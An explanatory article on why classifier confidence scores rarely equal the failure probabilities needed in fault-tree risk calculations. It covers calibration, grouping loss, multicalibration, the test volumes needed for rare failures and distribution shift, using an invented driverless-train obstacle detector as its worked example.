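# Using model confidence scores as probabilities in system risk calculations

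## What do a confidence score and a system risk calculation each measure?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a system causes harm by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to that harm. The calculation needs a failure probability for every part that matters. For a valve or a relay, engineers take that number from records of how often similar parts have failed. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image classifier that detects obstacles on a railway track. A classifier gives each output a confidence score between 0 and 1. People often read this score as the chance that the output is right, so subtracting it from 1 seems to give the failure probability that the risk calculation needs.

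A hypothetical driverless train has a camera-based obstacle detector that misses 2% of obstacles by day and 12% at night. Four out of five obstacles appear by day, so the detector misses 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4% of obstacles overall. A second detector with its own sensor also misses 4% overall, and the train brakes if either detector reports an obstacle. The camera detector's 4% miss rate is a frequency over many obstacles. Its classifier also outputs a score for each picture, but it computes that score without using the miss rate.

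### How a classifier produces its score

For each picture, the classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit. Suppose the classes are "clear track" and "obstacle", with logits of 4 and 1. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Here e⁴ is 54.6 and e¹ is 2.7, so "clear track" gets 54.6 / 57.3 = 0.95 and "obstacle" gets 0.05. The classifier outputs the class with the larger value, and that value, the softmax score, usually serves as its confidence score. Softmax scores look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1, but this is true for any set of logits, including those of an untrained network.

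What would justify reading the score as a probability is calibration, the agreement between scores and frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition that amounts to this:

P(correct | score = s) = s, for every s from 0 to 1.

If a model's scores are calibrated, 80 of 100 outputs with a score of 0.8 should be correct. The calibration of one score can't be checked, because a single output is either right or wrong. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that measuring calibration takes a whole dataset.

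Scores vary continuously, so even a large test set holds few outputs with exactly the same score. Researchers therefore group the outputs into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. Take 1,000 invented outputs from an overconfident classifier:

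| Score range | Outputs | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.065, or 6.5%. The bottom row matters most for risk work. Its scores imply that 3% of the outputs are wrong, but 8% are. An engineer who used 1 minus the score as the failure probability would therefore understate it by a factor of 2.7, although the gap is only five percentage points. A low ECE can also come from an uninformative score. Valdenegro-Toro describes a classifier that gives every output the same score. If that score equals the classifier's overall accuracy, the calibration is perfect, but nobody can use the score to tell a doubtful picture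 from an easy one.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were mostly overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) of image and text classifiers was typically between 4% and 10%, but it reached 16.5% for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They could not establish the cause, but they offered a plausible mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the training loss by pushing the scores closer to 1.

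They also recommended temperature scaling, a form of recalibration, which means using held-out data to adjust a trained model's scores so that they match observed frequencies. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. With T = 2, the logits 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the score for "clear track" falls from 0.95 to 0.82. To choose T, an engineer runs the model on fresh labelled examples and finds the value that gives the true labels the highest likelihood. This reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on test pictures from the same source as those used to fit T. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applied the same correction to newer families of models before comparing them, because a general tendency to score too high or too low can hide other differences in calibration.

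Temperature scaling is now the most popular recalibration method, according to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), and is included in the widely used library Scikit-learn. It divides all logits by the same positive number, the temperature, which is fitted to labelled data. Chatbots use the same formula to control randomness, but there people usually set the temperature by hand. Temperature scaling keeps the logits in the same order, so the classifier's top choice never changes. If the train acts on that top choice, recalibration does not change the detector's 4% miss rate. When a component is very reliable, a small calibration set may contain no errors. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, and every confidence score moves to 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest guarding against this by preventing the fit from raising the model's confidence above its original level.

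Researchers have also designed out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, which are meant to rise as an input becomes less like the training data. A detector trained on summer pictures should give a picture of a snow-covered track a high OOD score, whichever class it assigns.

### How a fault tree combines failures

A risk calculation usually starts from the harmful event and works backwards to its causes. The standard tool is the fault tree, a diagram that builds a system failure out of component failures joined by AND and OR gates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taught the technique to its staff and contractors since 1975, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, turned the course material into a reference text. For the invented train, with a brake that fails once in 10,000 uses, a small tree looks like this:

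```
Train does not stop for an obstacle
└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Camera detector misses the obstacle   0.04
   │  └─ Second detector misses the obstacle   0.04
   └─ Brakes fail                              0.0001
```

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the arithmetic for both gates. For an AND gate, the probability that A and B both fail is the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B fails given that A has failed. If the failures are independent, the second factor is B's own failure probability, so two detectors that each miss an obstacle with probability 0.04 both miss it with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. If the second detector missed every obstacle that the camera missed, the probability would be 0.04, which is 25 times higher.

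An OR gate adds the two probabilities and subtracts the probability that both events happen: 0.0016 + 0.0001 − 0.00000016, or about 0.0017. Analysts usually drop the subtracted term when the probabilities are below 0.1, which can only overstate the risk. But multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate as if failures were independent understates the risk when components tend to fail together.

These figures are probabilities per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which a component must work, in this case one obstacle on the track. Safety targets are often given as hourly rates instead. The hourly hazard rate equals the number of demands per hour times the probability of failure per demand. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) works through such a calculation for driverless freight trains and assumes two demands in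 24 hours, counting both obstacles and degraded camera images. At that rate, the invented train fails to stop 2/24 × 0.0017 = 0.00014 times per hour, or about once in 7,000 hours. This is about 1,400 times the study's target for wrongly reporting a clear track, which is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours.

Converting a rate back to a probability requires a period of exposure. NASA uses the formula P = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the hourly rate and t is the number of hours. When λt is small, P is close to λt. Over 500 hours, the train has about a 7% chance of failing to stop at least once.

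The result is a composed risk estimate, a system-level probability calculated from component-level ones, and it can be no better than the numbers at the bottom of the tree. NASA ranks the sources for those numbers, with mission data on the component first, then mission data on similar designs, then various kinds of tests and databases, and standard reliability handbooks last. All of these sources draw on experience with the component or with others like it, and the list does not include numbers that a component computes about its own output.

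### Four things called "confidence"

The word "confidence" is part of the reason people are tempted to use a model's score as a probability in a risk calculation. Engineers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the word for quite different quantities, and on the invented train four of these could all be above 90%.

The classifier's score of 0.95 for "clear track" applies to one picture, and the next picture gets another score. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) argues that this continuous value has no direct meaning in safety engineering, where a fault has either occurred or not. The paper considers the score naturally suited to a runtime alarm, where the system treats an output as suspect and reacts when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers then measure how many faults the alarm catches and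 how many it misses. The alarm's measured miss rate can enter the fault tree, but the score itself does not. The paper adds that safety is a property of the whole car, plane or train, so no technique can make a neural network safe on its own.

The fault tree requires the detector's long-run failure rate, which is 4% of obstacles. Someone might loosely call this 96% confidence in the detector. The rate depends on both the detector and its mix of day and night running, and it stays the same from one picture to the next as long as that mix does. It also counts only missed obstacles, whereas a calibrated score covers errors of every kind, including false alarms on an empty track.

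Statistical confidence is needed because nobody observes the long-run miss rate directly. If engineers test the detector on 1,000 obstacles and it misses 40, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 3% to 5%. With 10,000 obstacles and 400 misses, it would shrink to about 3.6% to 4.4%. The 95% is the same in both cases because it describes how often intervals built this way contain the true rate, not how good the detector is. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, note that IEC 61508, a general international standard for computer-based safety systems, requires more than 70% confidence in hardware failure-rate data, while some of its worked examples use 95% and 99%.

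Bloomfield and his co-authors study an assessor's belief in a safety claim, such as the claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the sample. The assessor also has to allow for the chance that the test conditions did not resemble the real railway, or that the argument connecting the evidence to the claim contains a mistake. Bloomfield and his co-authors express this belief as a probability and show that it affects the risk figure. In an experiment, twelve safety experts judged a protection system against safety integrity level 2, the band that covers failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01 per demand. Three of them doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the system belonged in the band or a better one, but the failure probability calculated from its judgements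 was 0.01, the band's upper limit, because a small chance of a much higher failure rate raised the average.

They also derive a bound for assessors who will commit to only one statement. Suppose an assessor believes, with doubt x, that the failure probability is no higher than y. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the assessor is right, and the system fails on every demand if the assessor is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then (1 − x) × y + x, or x + y − xy. To support a requirement of one failure in 1,000 by claiming one in 10,000, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of the stronger claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative, since few systems fail every time when a claim about them is false. Under this bound, an assessor who is 99% sure that the train's two detectors jointly miss no more than 0.0016 of obstacles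 can guarantee only that the chance of missing the next one is no more than 0.0116, about seven times as high. Halving the miss rate of both detectors would reduce the 0.0016 to 0.0004 but still leave that bound above 0.01.

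## When does a confidence score equal the failure probability a risk calculation needs?

Averaged over many outputs, calibrated scores do give an error rate. Suppose the train's classifier labels 1,000 pictures, with a score of 0.99 on 900 of them and 0.90 on the other 100. If the scores are calibrated, about 9 labels in the larger group are wrong and about 10 in the smaller one, which makes 19 errors, or 1.9%. The average of 1 minus the score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019, the same number. In general:

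P(error) = average of P(error | score) = average of (1 − score).

The first step holds for any score, because the overall error rate is the weighted average of the groups' error rates. The second step replaces each group's error rate with 1 minus its score, which is valid only if the scores are calibrated.

Researchers use this identity to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that under certain assumptions the average confidence score is an unbiased and consistent estimate of accuracy, meaning that it is right on average and approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. They also derived confidence intervals for the estimate.

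If calibration is imperfect, the average of 1 minus the score can differ from the true error rate by at most the expected calibration error (ECE), because the gaps in the separate bins either add up or partly cancel. In the previous section's 1,000 invented outputs, every bin was overconfident, so the gaps added up. The average of 1 minus the score was 10.8% and the true error rate was 17.3%, a difference equal to the ECE of 6.5 percentage points.

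Engineers need labelled outputs from a population to establish that scores are calibrated for it, and they can find that population's error rate by counting the mistakes in the same outputs. The scores therefore add information only when engineers want the error rate for a new batch of unlabelled pictures, perhaps one with more low scores than usual, and can trust that each score still corresponds to the same probability of error.

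### The model's errors must be the failures in the tree

The identity gives the rate of errors of every kind, but the fault tree counts only missed obstacles. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show an obstacle, a classifier might correctly report 50 of the obstacles with a score of 1 and label the other 9,950 pictures "clear track" with a score of 0.995. Fifty of those labels are wrong, so the scores are calibrated almost exactly. The average of 1 minus the score is 0.5%, but the classifier misses half of all obstacles.

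*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) warns that when one class is rare, a model can approach 100% accuracy by assigning everything to the common class. It adds that models trained on such data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Most recalibration methods adjust all classes in the same way, so they can correct the overall average while widening the gap between classes. The paper therefore fits separate parameters for each class, and reports that its tool reduced the error of performance estimates by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

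Engineers can estimate the miss rate from scores that are calibrated for each class. The score for "obstacle" is 0.005 on each of the 9,950 pictures labelled clear, which adds up to about 50 expected misses. The 50 reported obstacles bring the total to about 100 obstacles, so the estimated miss rate is 50 out of 100. This calculation needs the score for "obstacle" on every picture, including those where "obstacle" was not the top choice.

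The risk calculation also needs the probability of failure per demand, which here means per obstacle, not per picture. Suppose a train takes ten pictures as it approaches an obstacle, brakes if any of them triggers a report, and misses the obstacle in 10% of pictures. If the misses were independent, all ten pictures would fail for one obstacle in ten billion. If the misses all came from dark objects that the camera can't pick out in any picture, all ten would fail for one obstacle in ten. The scores could be perfectly calibrated for single pictures in both cases.

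Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, used fault trees to break down safety targets for robots, including underwater vehicles, into requirements for their learned components. For a classifier, they assess the probability that it misclassifies a random input. They estimate this probability from evidence on how often small changes to an input alter the label, weighted by the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use. They do not use the classifier's own confidence score as the estimate.

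### The scores must be calibrated on the demands met in use

The operational profile matters for ordinary software too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Test results therefore predict a program's reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs it will receive.

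Calibration also depends on where the detector is used. Suppose the train has a better camera detector, which misses 0.5% of obstacles by day and 5.5% at night, and 90% of its encounters with obstacles happen by day. The detector gives every encounter a score of 0.99 as its probability of detecting the obstacle. Its average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, so the score is perfectly calibrated on this line. On a freight line where half the encounters happen at night, the same detector would miss 3% of obstacles and still give every encounter a score of 0.99. An engineer who looked only at the scores could not tell the two lines apart.

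### The score must hold in each condition that affects the other components

This score can be misleading even on the line where it was calibrated, for example if the system also has a second safeguard that fails on 1% of obstacles by day and 20% at night, and the two components fail independently within each condition.

| | Day | Night | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 90% | 10% | 100% |
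| Detector's score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detector misses | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Second safeguard fails | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Both fail | 0.005% | 1.1% | 0.1145% |

The true probability that both fail is 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.001145. An engineer who multiplied the two averages at the AND gate would get 0.01 × 0.029 = 0.00029, about a quarter of the true value. The product is wrong even though each average is correct and the detector is perfectly calibrated, because both components are most likely to fail at night, when 96% of the joint failures happen.

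The size of the mistake is the covariance between the two failure rates as conditions vary:

P(both fail) = (average rate 1) × (average rate 2) + covariance.

With two conditions, the covariance is the product of the conditions' shares and each component's difference in failure rate: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.000855. Adding this to 0.00029 gives the true figure. If either component failed equally often by day and at night, its difference would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the right answer. Multiplying can also overstate the risk. If the second safeguard used heat sensors and failed on 3% of obstacles by day and 2% at night, its average would still be 2.9%, but the true joint probability would be 0.000245, slightly below the product. The same two averages can therefore occur with joint probabilities that differ by a factor of almost five.

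A score of 0.995 by day and 0.945 at night would solve the problem. It is as well calibrated as the uniform 0.99 and also matches the detector's success rate within each condition. An engineer could then multiply the failure rates separately for day and night and average the results. The AND gate calculation requires a score that stays calibrated after the engineer accounts for everything else that affects the second component.

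*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, shows that multiplying confidence estimates can work well when the conditions for it are met. The paper covers systems whose safety proof depends on several assumptions, such as how noisy the sensors are. A monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and a formula combines these estimates into a confidence that the proof applies. The paper proves limits on the calibration error of the result for two formulas, the product and the weighted average. In tests on an underwater vehicle and the mountain car, a standard control problem, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones. However, the paper treats the assumptions as conditionally independent, and formulas fitted to data linking the monitors with the assumptions did better still. Such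 data would reveal the night-time problem on the train, which calibrating each component separately would miss.

### Grouping loss

The uniform score of 0.99 hides a measurable difference between day and night, which *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls grouping loss. In the paper's example, a calibrated model gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Exactly 60% of the group has cancer, but the score would be wrong for both halves of the group if everyone in one half had cancer and only 20% of the other half did.

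Formally, let Q be the true probability that an output is correct given everything in the input, and let S be the score. For the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between predicted probabilities and outcomes, grouping loss is the variance of Q among inputs that share the same S, averaged over all scores. The total expected loss then has three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

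Irreducible loss comes from randomness that no model could predict. Calibration loss is zero if the scores match the observed frequencies, but grouping loss can still be large. In the train example, Q averages 0.995 by day and 0.945 at night, while S is always 0.99. The difference between day and night contributes 0.9 × 0.005² + 0.1 × 0.045² = 0.000225 to the variance of Q. This is small beside an error rate of 1%, but ignoring the same difference made the calculated joint failure probability too low by a factor of four. Differences in probability that matter for rare failures are small, and grouping loss makes them smaller still by squaring them.

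Nobody can observe Q directly, so Perez-Lebel and her or his colleagues can only estimate a lower bound.

One method estimates how much accuracy varies among outputs with similar scores. It sorts a model's outputs into bins by score and trains a small decision tree to split each bin into regions, using the features that the network computes just before its final layer. On held-out data, it then compares the share of correct outputs between the regions of a bin, correcting for sampling noise and bin width. The estimate misses any variation within a region.

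They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on test photographs from the same collection, but most networks showed a substantial amount on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. One network was strongly overconfident in one part of the data and underconfident in another, although its scores were calibrated overall. They also tested a language model that sorted questions by topic, and found grouping loss on topics that were new to it but no evidence of any on topics from its training.

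Recalibration did not remove the grouping loss. It only maps each score to a new one, so inputs that shared a score before still share one afterwards. On the train, a day input and a night input with the same score would both get the same new score.

The estimate of grouping loss is only a lower bound, so a high estimate is a good reason to reject a model's scores as probabilities for individual cases. A low estimate is much weaker evidence in their favour, because the true loss may be higher and a loss as small as 0.000225 can matter at an AND gate.

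### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a requirement that rules out some of these hidden differences. The motivation was fairness. For example, a lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. The predictions would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would refuse loans to its creditworthy members.

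Their remedy, multicalibration, starts with a family of groups chosen in advance. The family could include every group that a small decision tree can pick out from the input data, and the groups may overlap. A model is multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated to within a tolerance α in every group of the family. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that learns such a model from labelled examples. They also show that an existing model can be made multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

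For the train, the family would have to include day and night, and the tolerance would have to be small. The uniform score of 0.99 is off by 0.005 during the day and 0.045 at night, so it would pass with α = 0.05. It would fail with α = 0.01, but a model that predicted a daytime miss rate of 1.5% instead of 0.5% could still pass. A useful tolerance has to be well below the failure probabilities themselves, which requires a lot of data. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(α⁶γ⁶), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population, so halving α requires 64 times as many examples. They improve on this bound, but smaller tolerances and smaller groups still need more data.

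Multicalibration doesn't guarantee calibrated scores for a single input or for a group outside the family. If the family contains day and night but not fog, the scores may be badly wrong in fog. The group that matters most at the AND gate is the obstacles that the second safeguard misses. The detector misses 0.001145 / 0.029 = 3.9% of those, compared with 1% of all obstacles. Engineers can identify this group in a test where they know what was on the track, but the train can't recognise it from a camera picture, so it is hard to include in a family of groups defined by the input.

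### Errors must not concentrate where the harm is greatest

A risk calculation often then multiplies the failure probability by the average harm of a failure. This step can fail for the same reason as multiplication at an AND gate. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 obstacles are branches and 100 are people, and that the detector misses 0.5% of the branches and 5.5% of the people. Its average miss rate is again 1%, or 10 obstacles in 1,000. On average, 5.5 of those 10 are people, compared with 1 if the detector missed branches and people at the same rate. An estimate of deaths based on the average miss rate would therefore be too low by a factor of 5.5, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

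In *Design and Evaluation of Object Classifiers for Probabilistic Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Ullah, Fan and Wongpiromsarn object to overall measures such as the ECE because mistakes about some classes are acceptable in a self-driving car, but mistakes about pedestrians are not. They propose checking each class separately by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to it across a test set and comparing the total with the number of pictures that really belong to it. They repeat this on random subsets to see how much the difference varies.

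They compared two networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network with the better ECE, 0.0104 against 0.0142, was worse on this measure for one of the ten digits, although both networks recognised almost all of its 892 examples. An engineer who cared mainly about that digit would have chosen the wrong network by relying on ECE. However, class totals can also mislead, because a model can reach the right total by giving real pedestrians too low a probability of being pedestrians and lamp posts too high a probability. A small gap therefore does not prove that the scores are calibrated for that class.

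### How small a failure probability can a score support?

Safety targets are often far below 1%. The target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for driverless freight trains, at two demands a day, equals about one failure in 800,000 demands. The ECE is nearly useless at this scale because it averages over all outputs. Suppose that half of a classifier's outputs have a score of 0.9999 and that one in 1,000 of these is wrong, instead of the one in 10,000 that the score implies. The scores understate the failure probability by a factor of ten, but this adds only 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 percentage points to the ECE. Even after recalibration, the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE 28 times that amount.

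Ruchkin and colleagues use two stricter measures. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap at any score. The conservative calibration error, which they introduced, is the largest gap in the overconfident direction. It ignores underconfidence because false alarms are safe, unlike missed alarms. Both measures suit safety better than an average, but even when they are small, the true failure probability can be many times the claimed one. If two independent components each have a claimed failure probability of 0.001 that could be too low by 0.01, the probability that both fail could be 0.011² ≈ 0.00012 instead of the claimed 0.000001.

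Engineers have to test whether a very high score is accurate, and the best possible result is no failures. If a component fails with probability p on each independent demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, that happens when np is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Zero failures in n trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is at most about 3/n.

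| Failure probability to support | Failure-free demands needed | Time at two demands a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 41 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,100 years |

One failure during the test raises the required number of demands by more than half, to about 4.7/p. The rule also applies to scores. To support the claim that outputs with a score of 0.999999 are wrong only once in a million, engineers would need three million labelled outputs with that score and no mistakes among them.

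### Testing and prior evidence

Software engineers faced this problem long before learned components became common. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that software fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

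Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which may apply to the obstacle detector. If a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly, the test can be much shorter than the period of use it represents. For a system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, because slow systems usually need longer for each input and testers also have to determine whether each answer was right.

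A computer that takes a tenth of a second per obstacle encounter could replay three million of them in three and a half days. The difficulty is obtaining three million independent encounters that resemble those on the railway, with a reliable record of what was on the track. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They think the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the method for judging the answers can be trusted.

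Their 1993 paper treats the problem in terms of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time t without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t. More generally, the probability that it survives a further time u is t / (t + u). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer can be 90% sure only that the program will survive the next 111. An observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

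Engineers usually know how a system was built, what checks it passed and how similar systems have performed, and this evidence can reduce the testing needed. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives figures for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. The 3/n rule gives a similar figure, 300 million, for a rate of exactly one death per 100 million miles. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough.

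That is a reduction by a factor of four, but it depends mostly on the prior belief. On their own, 69 million miles without a death support only a rate of about four deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor needs separate grounds for believing that the car is 100 times better than the target, which are harder to find for a learned component. Bishop and colleagues note that machine learning undermines the mature methods for verifying conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that a good development record and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, but they did not expect the improvement to be dramatic.

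These limits vary with the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it and the confidence they require. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Other authors later credited them with a fixed limit of that kind, but Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading in 2011.

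Bishop and colleagues suggest a more modest claim, for example that a fleet has a 90% chance of getting through the next year without an accident. A small fleet operates first, and each accident-free period justifies operating for longer or with a larger fleet. To avoid optimistic assumptions, assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs. The method supports a decision about the next period of operation, but there is still no test result to enter in a fault tree that needs a failure probability of one in a million.

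## Does a calibrated score stay calibrated when operating conditions change?

The camera detector in the last example was perfectly calibrated on one line and badly calibrated on another. It can also lose its calibration without leaving the first line. Suppose the railway moves most of its traffic to the night, so that the share of obstacle encounters at night rises from 10% to 60%. The detector still misses 0.5% of obstacles by day and 5.5% at night, and it still gives every encounter a score of 0.99. Its overall miss rate becomes

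0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 5.5% = 3.5%.

A score of 0.99 used to correspond to 99% accuracy and now corresponds to 96.5%, although the detector itself has not changed. An engineer who kept using 1 minus the score would understate the failure probability by a factor of 3.5. The error is larger at the AND gate. The second safeguard fails on 1% of obstacles by day and 20% at night, so the probability that both components fail rises from 0.001145 to 0.4 × 0.00005 (day) + 0.6 × 0.011 (night) = 0.00662. Multiplying the two components' old average failure rates gives 0.00029, which is now too low by a factor of 23.

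Calibration is therefore a property of both a model and a population, and a claim that a model is calibrated means little unless it names the population. When only the mix of inputs changes, a score stays calibrated if it equals the true probability of a correct answer for each input. For example, if the detector gave 0.995 by day and 0.945 at night, its average score and accuracy would both fall to 0.965. If a score doesn't meet this condition, a new mix can turn grouping loss into calibration error.

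### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a model was trained or calibrated and the data it receives in use. Whether engineers can correct for it without new labels depends on what has stayed the same between the two sets of data.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example on the railway | Can unlabelled data correct for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | The right answer for a given picture | More night running | Yes, if the old data included such inputs |
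| The class frequencies (label shift) | What each class looks like | More fallen branches of the usual kind | Yes, if the classes still look the same |
| The relation between input and answer (concept shift) | Possibly every picture | Plastic sheeting now counts as an obstacle | No |

Label shift makes scores miscalibrated but doesn't change the miss rate per obstacle, because the obstacles look the same as before. Suppose 1% of pictures showed an obstacle when engineers calibrated the classifier, and 5% do now. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a picture with a given score shows an obstacle go up by the ratio of the new odds to the old, which is (5/95) / (1/99) = 5.2. A "clear track" label with a score of 0.998 used to be wrong once in 500 pictures and is now wrong about once in 97. In the fault tree, engineers can keep the failure probability per demand and only need to raise the number of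 demands per hour.

### Importance weighting

If only the inputs have changed, engineers can reuse their old labelled data by giving each example a weight:

weight = (how common such inputs are now) / (how common they were in the old data).

Suppose the railway has records of 10,000 obstacle encounters from before the timetable changed. The detector missed 45 of the 9,000 daytime obstacles and 55 of the 1,000 at night. Under the new timetable, 40% of encounters happen in daytime and 60% at night. Dividing each new share by the old one gives a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for daytime encounters and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for night encounters. The weighted number of misses is 45 × 0.44 + 55 × 6 = 350 in 10,000, so the calculation gives the correct miss rate of 3.5% without new labels.

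The estimate is less precise than the old one because it now depends mostly on 55 night-time misses that each count six times. The 95% margin of error grows from about 0.2 to about 0.9 percentage points. If the railway had tested the detector only by day, the night weight would be 0.6/0 and the method could not produce an estimate. The weights also have to be right. The timetable shows how many trains run at night, but the engineer has to assume how many obstacles each train meets. Photographs differ in far more ways than day and night, and for most of those differences nobody knows how common each kind of picture is.

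For label shift, the weights use class frequencies instead, and engineers can estimate the new frequencies from the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier outputs "obstacle" for 90% of pictures that contain an obstacle and 10% of those that don't. If it outputs "obstacle" for half of the new pictures, the share β that contain an obstacle must satisfy 0.9β + 0.1(1 − β) = 0.5, so β is 50%.

### Why no method works for every shift

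Both corrections depend on knowing which kind of shift has happened, and unlabelled data isn't enough to determine that. In an invented example, 1,000 pictures come from the old conditions. A dark shape appears in 180 of them, and it is an obstacle in 90 and a shadow in the other 90. Of the remaining 820 pictures, 10 contain an obstacle. The simple classifier reports an obstacle whenever it finds a dark shape, so it makes 90 false alarms and 10 misses, an error rate of 10%.

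In the new conditions, 500 of every 1,000 pictures show a dark shape. Either label shift or covariate shift could produce that number, but they would lead to different error rates. Under label shift, half the pictures would contain obstacles, as in the calculation above, and the classifier would make 50 false alarms and 50 misses, so its error rate would still be 10%. Covariate shift might occur because the new line runs through woodland with more branches and shadows. Half of the dark shapes would still be shadows, so the classifier would make 250 false alarms and about 6 misses, an error rate of about 26%.

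Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give an example of this kind with two overlapping bell curves and prove a general result. Suppose someone knows the old conditions completely and exactly how common every input is in the new ones. Without further assumptions about the classifier, this information determines its new accuracy only if it also determines how likely each answer is for every input in the new conditions. Anyone who knew those likelihoods could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original task. Every method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its users have stated it.

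Such a method can still work well on the shifts that usually occur in practice. Garg and colleagues choose a threshold on the confidence score so that, on old labelled data, the share of outputs below it equals the error rate. They then use the share of new outputs below the same threshold to estimate the new error rate. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. They acknowledge that the method must fail on some shifts. It fails on the night trains because the detector scores every encounter 0.99, so the share below any threshold is the same before and after the timetable changes.

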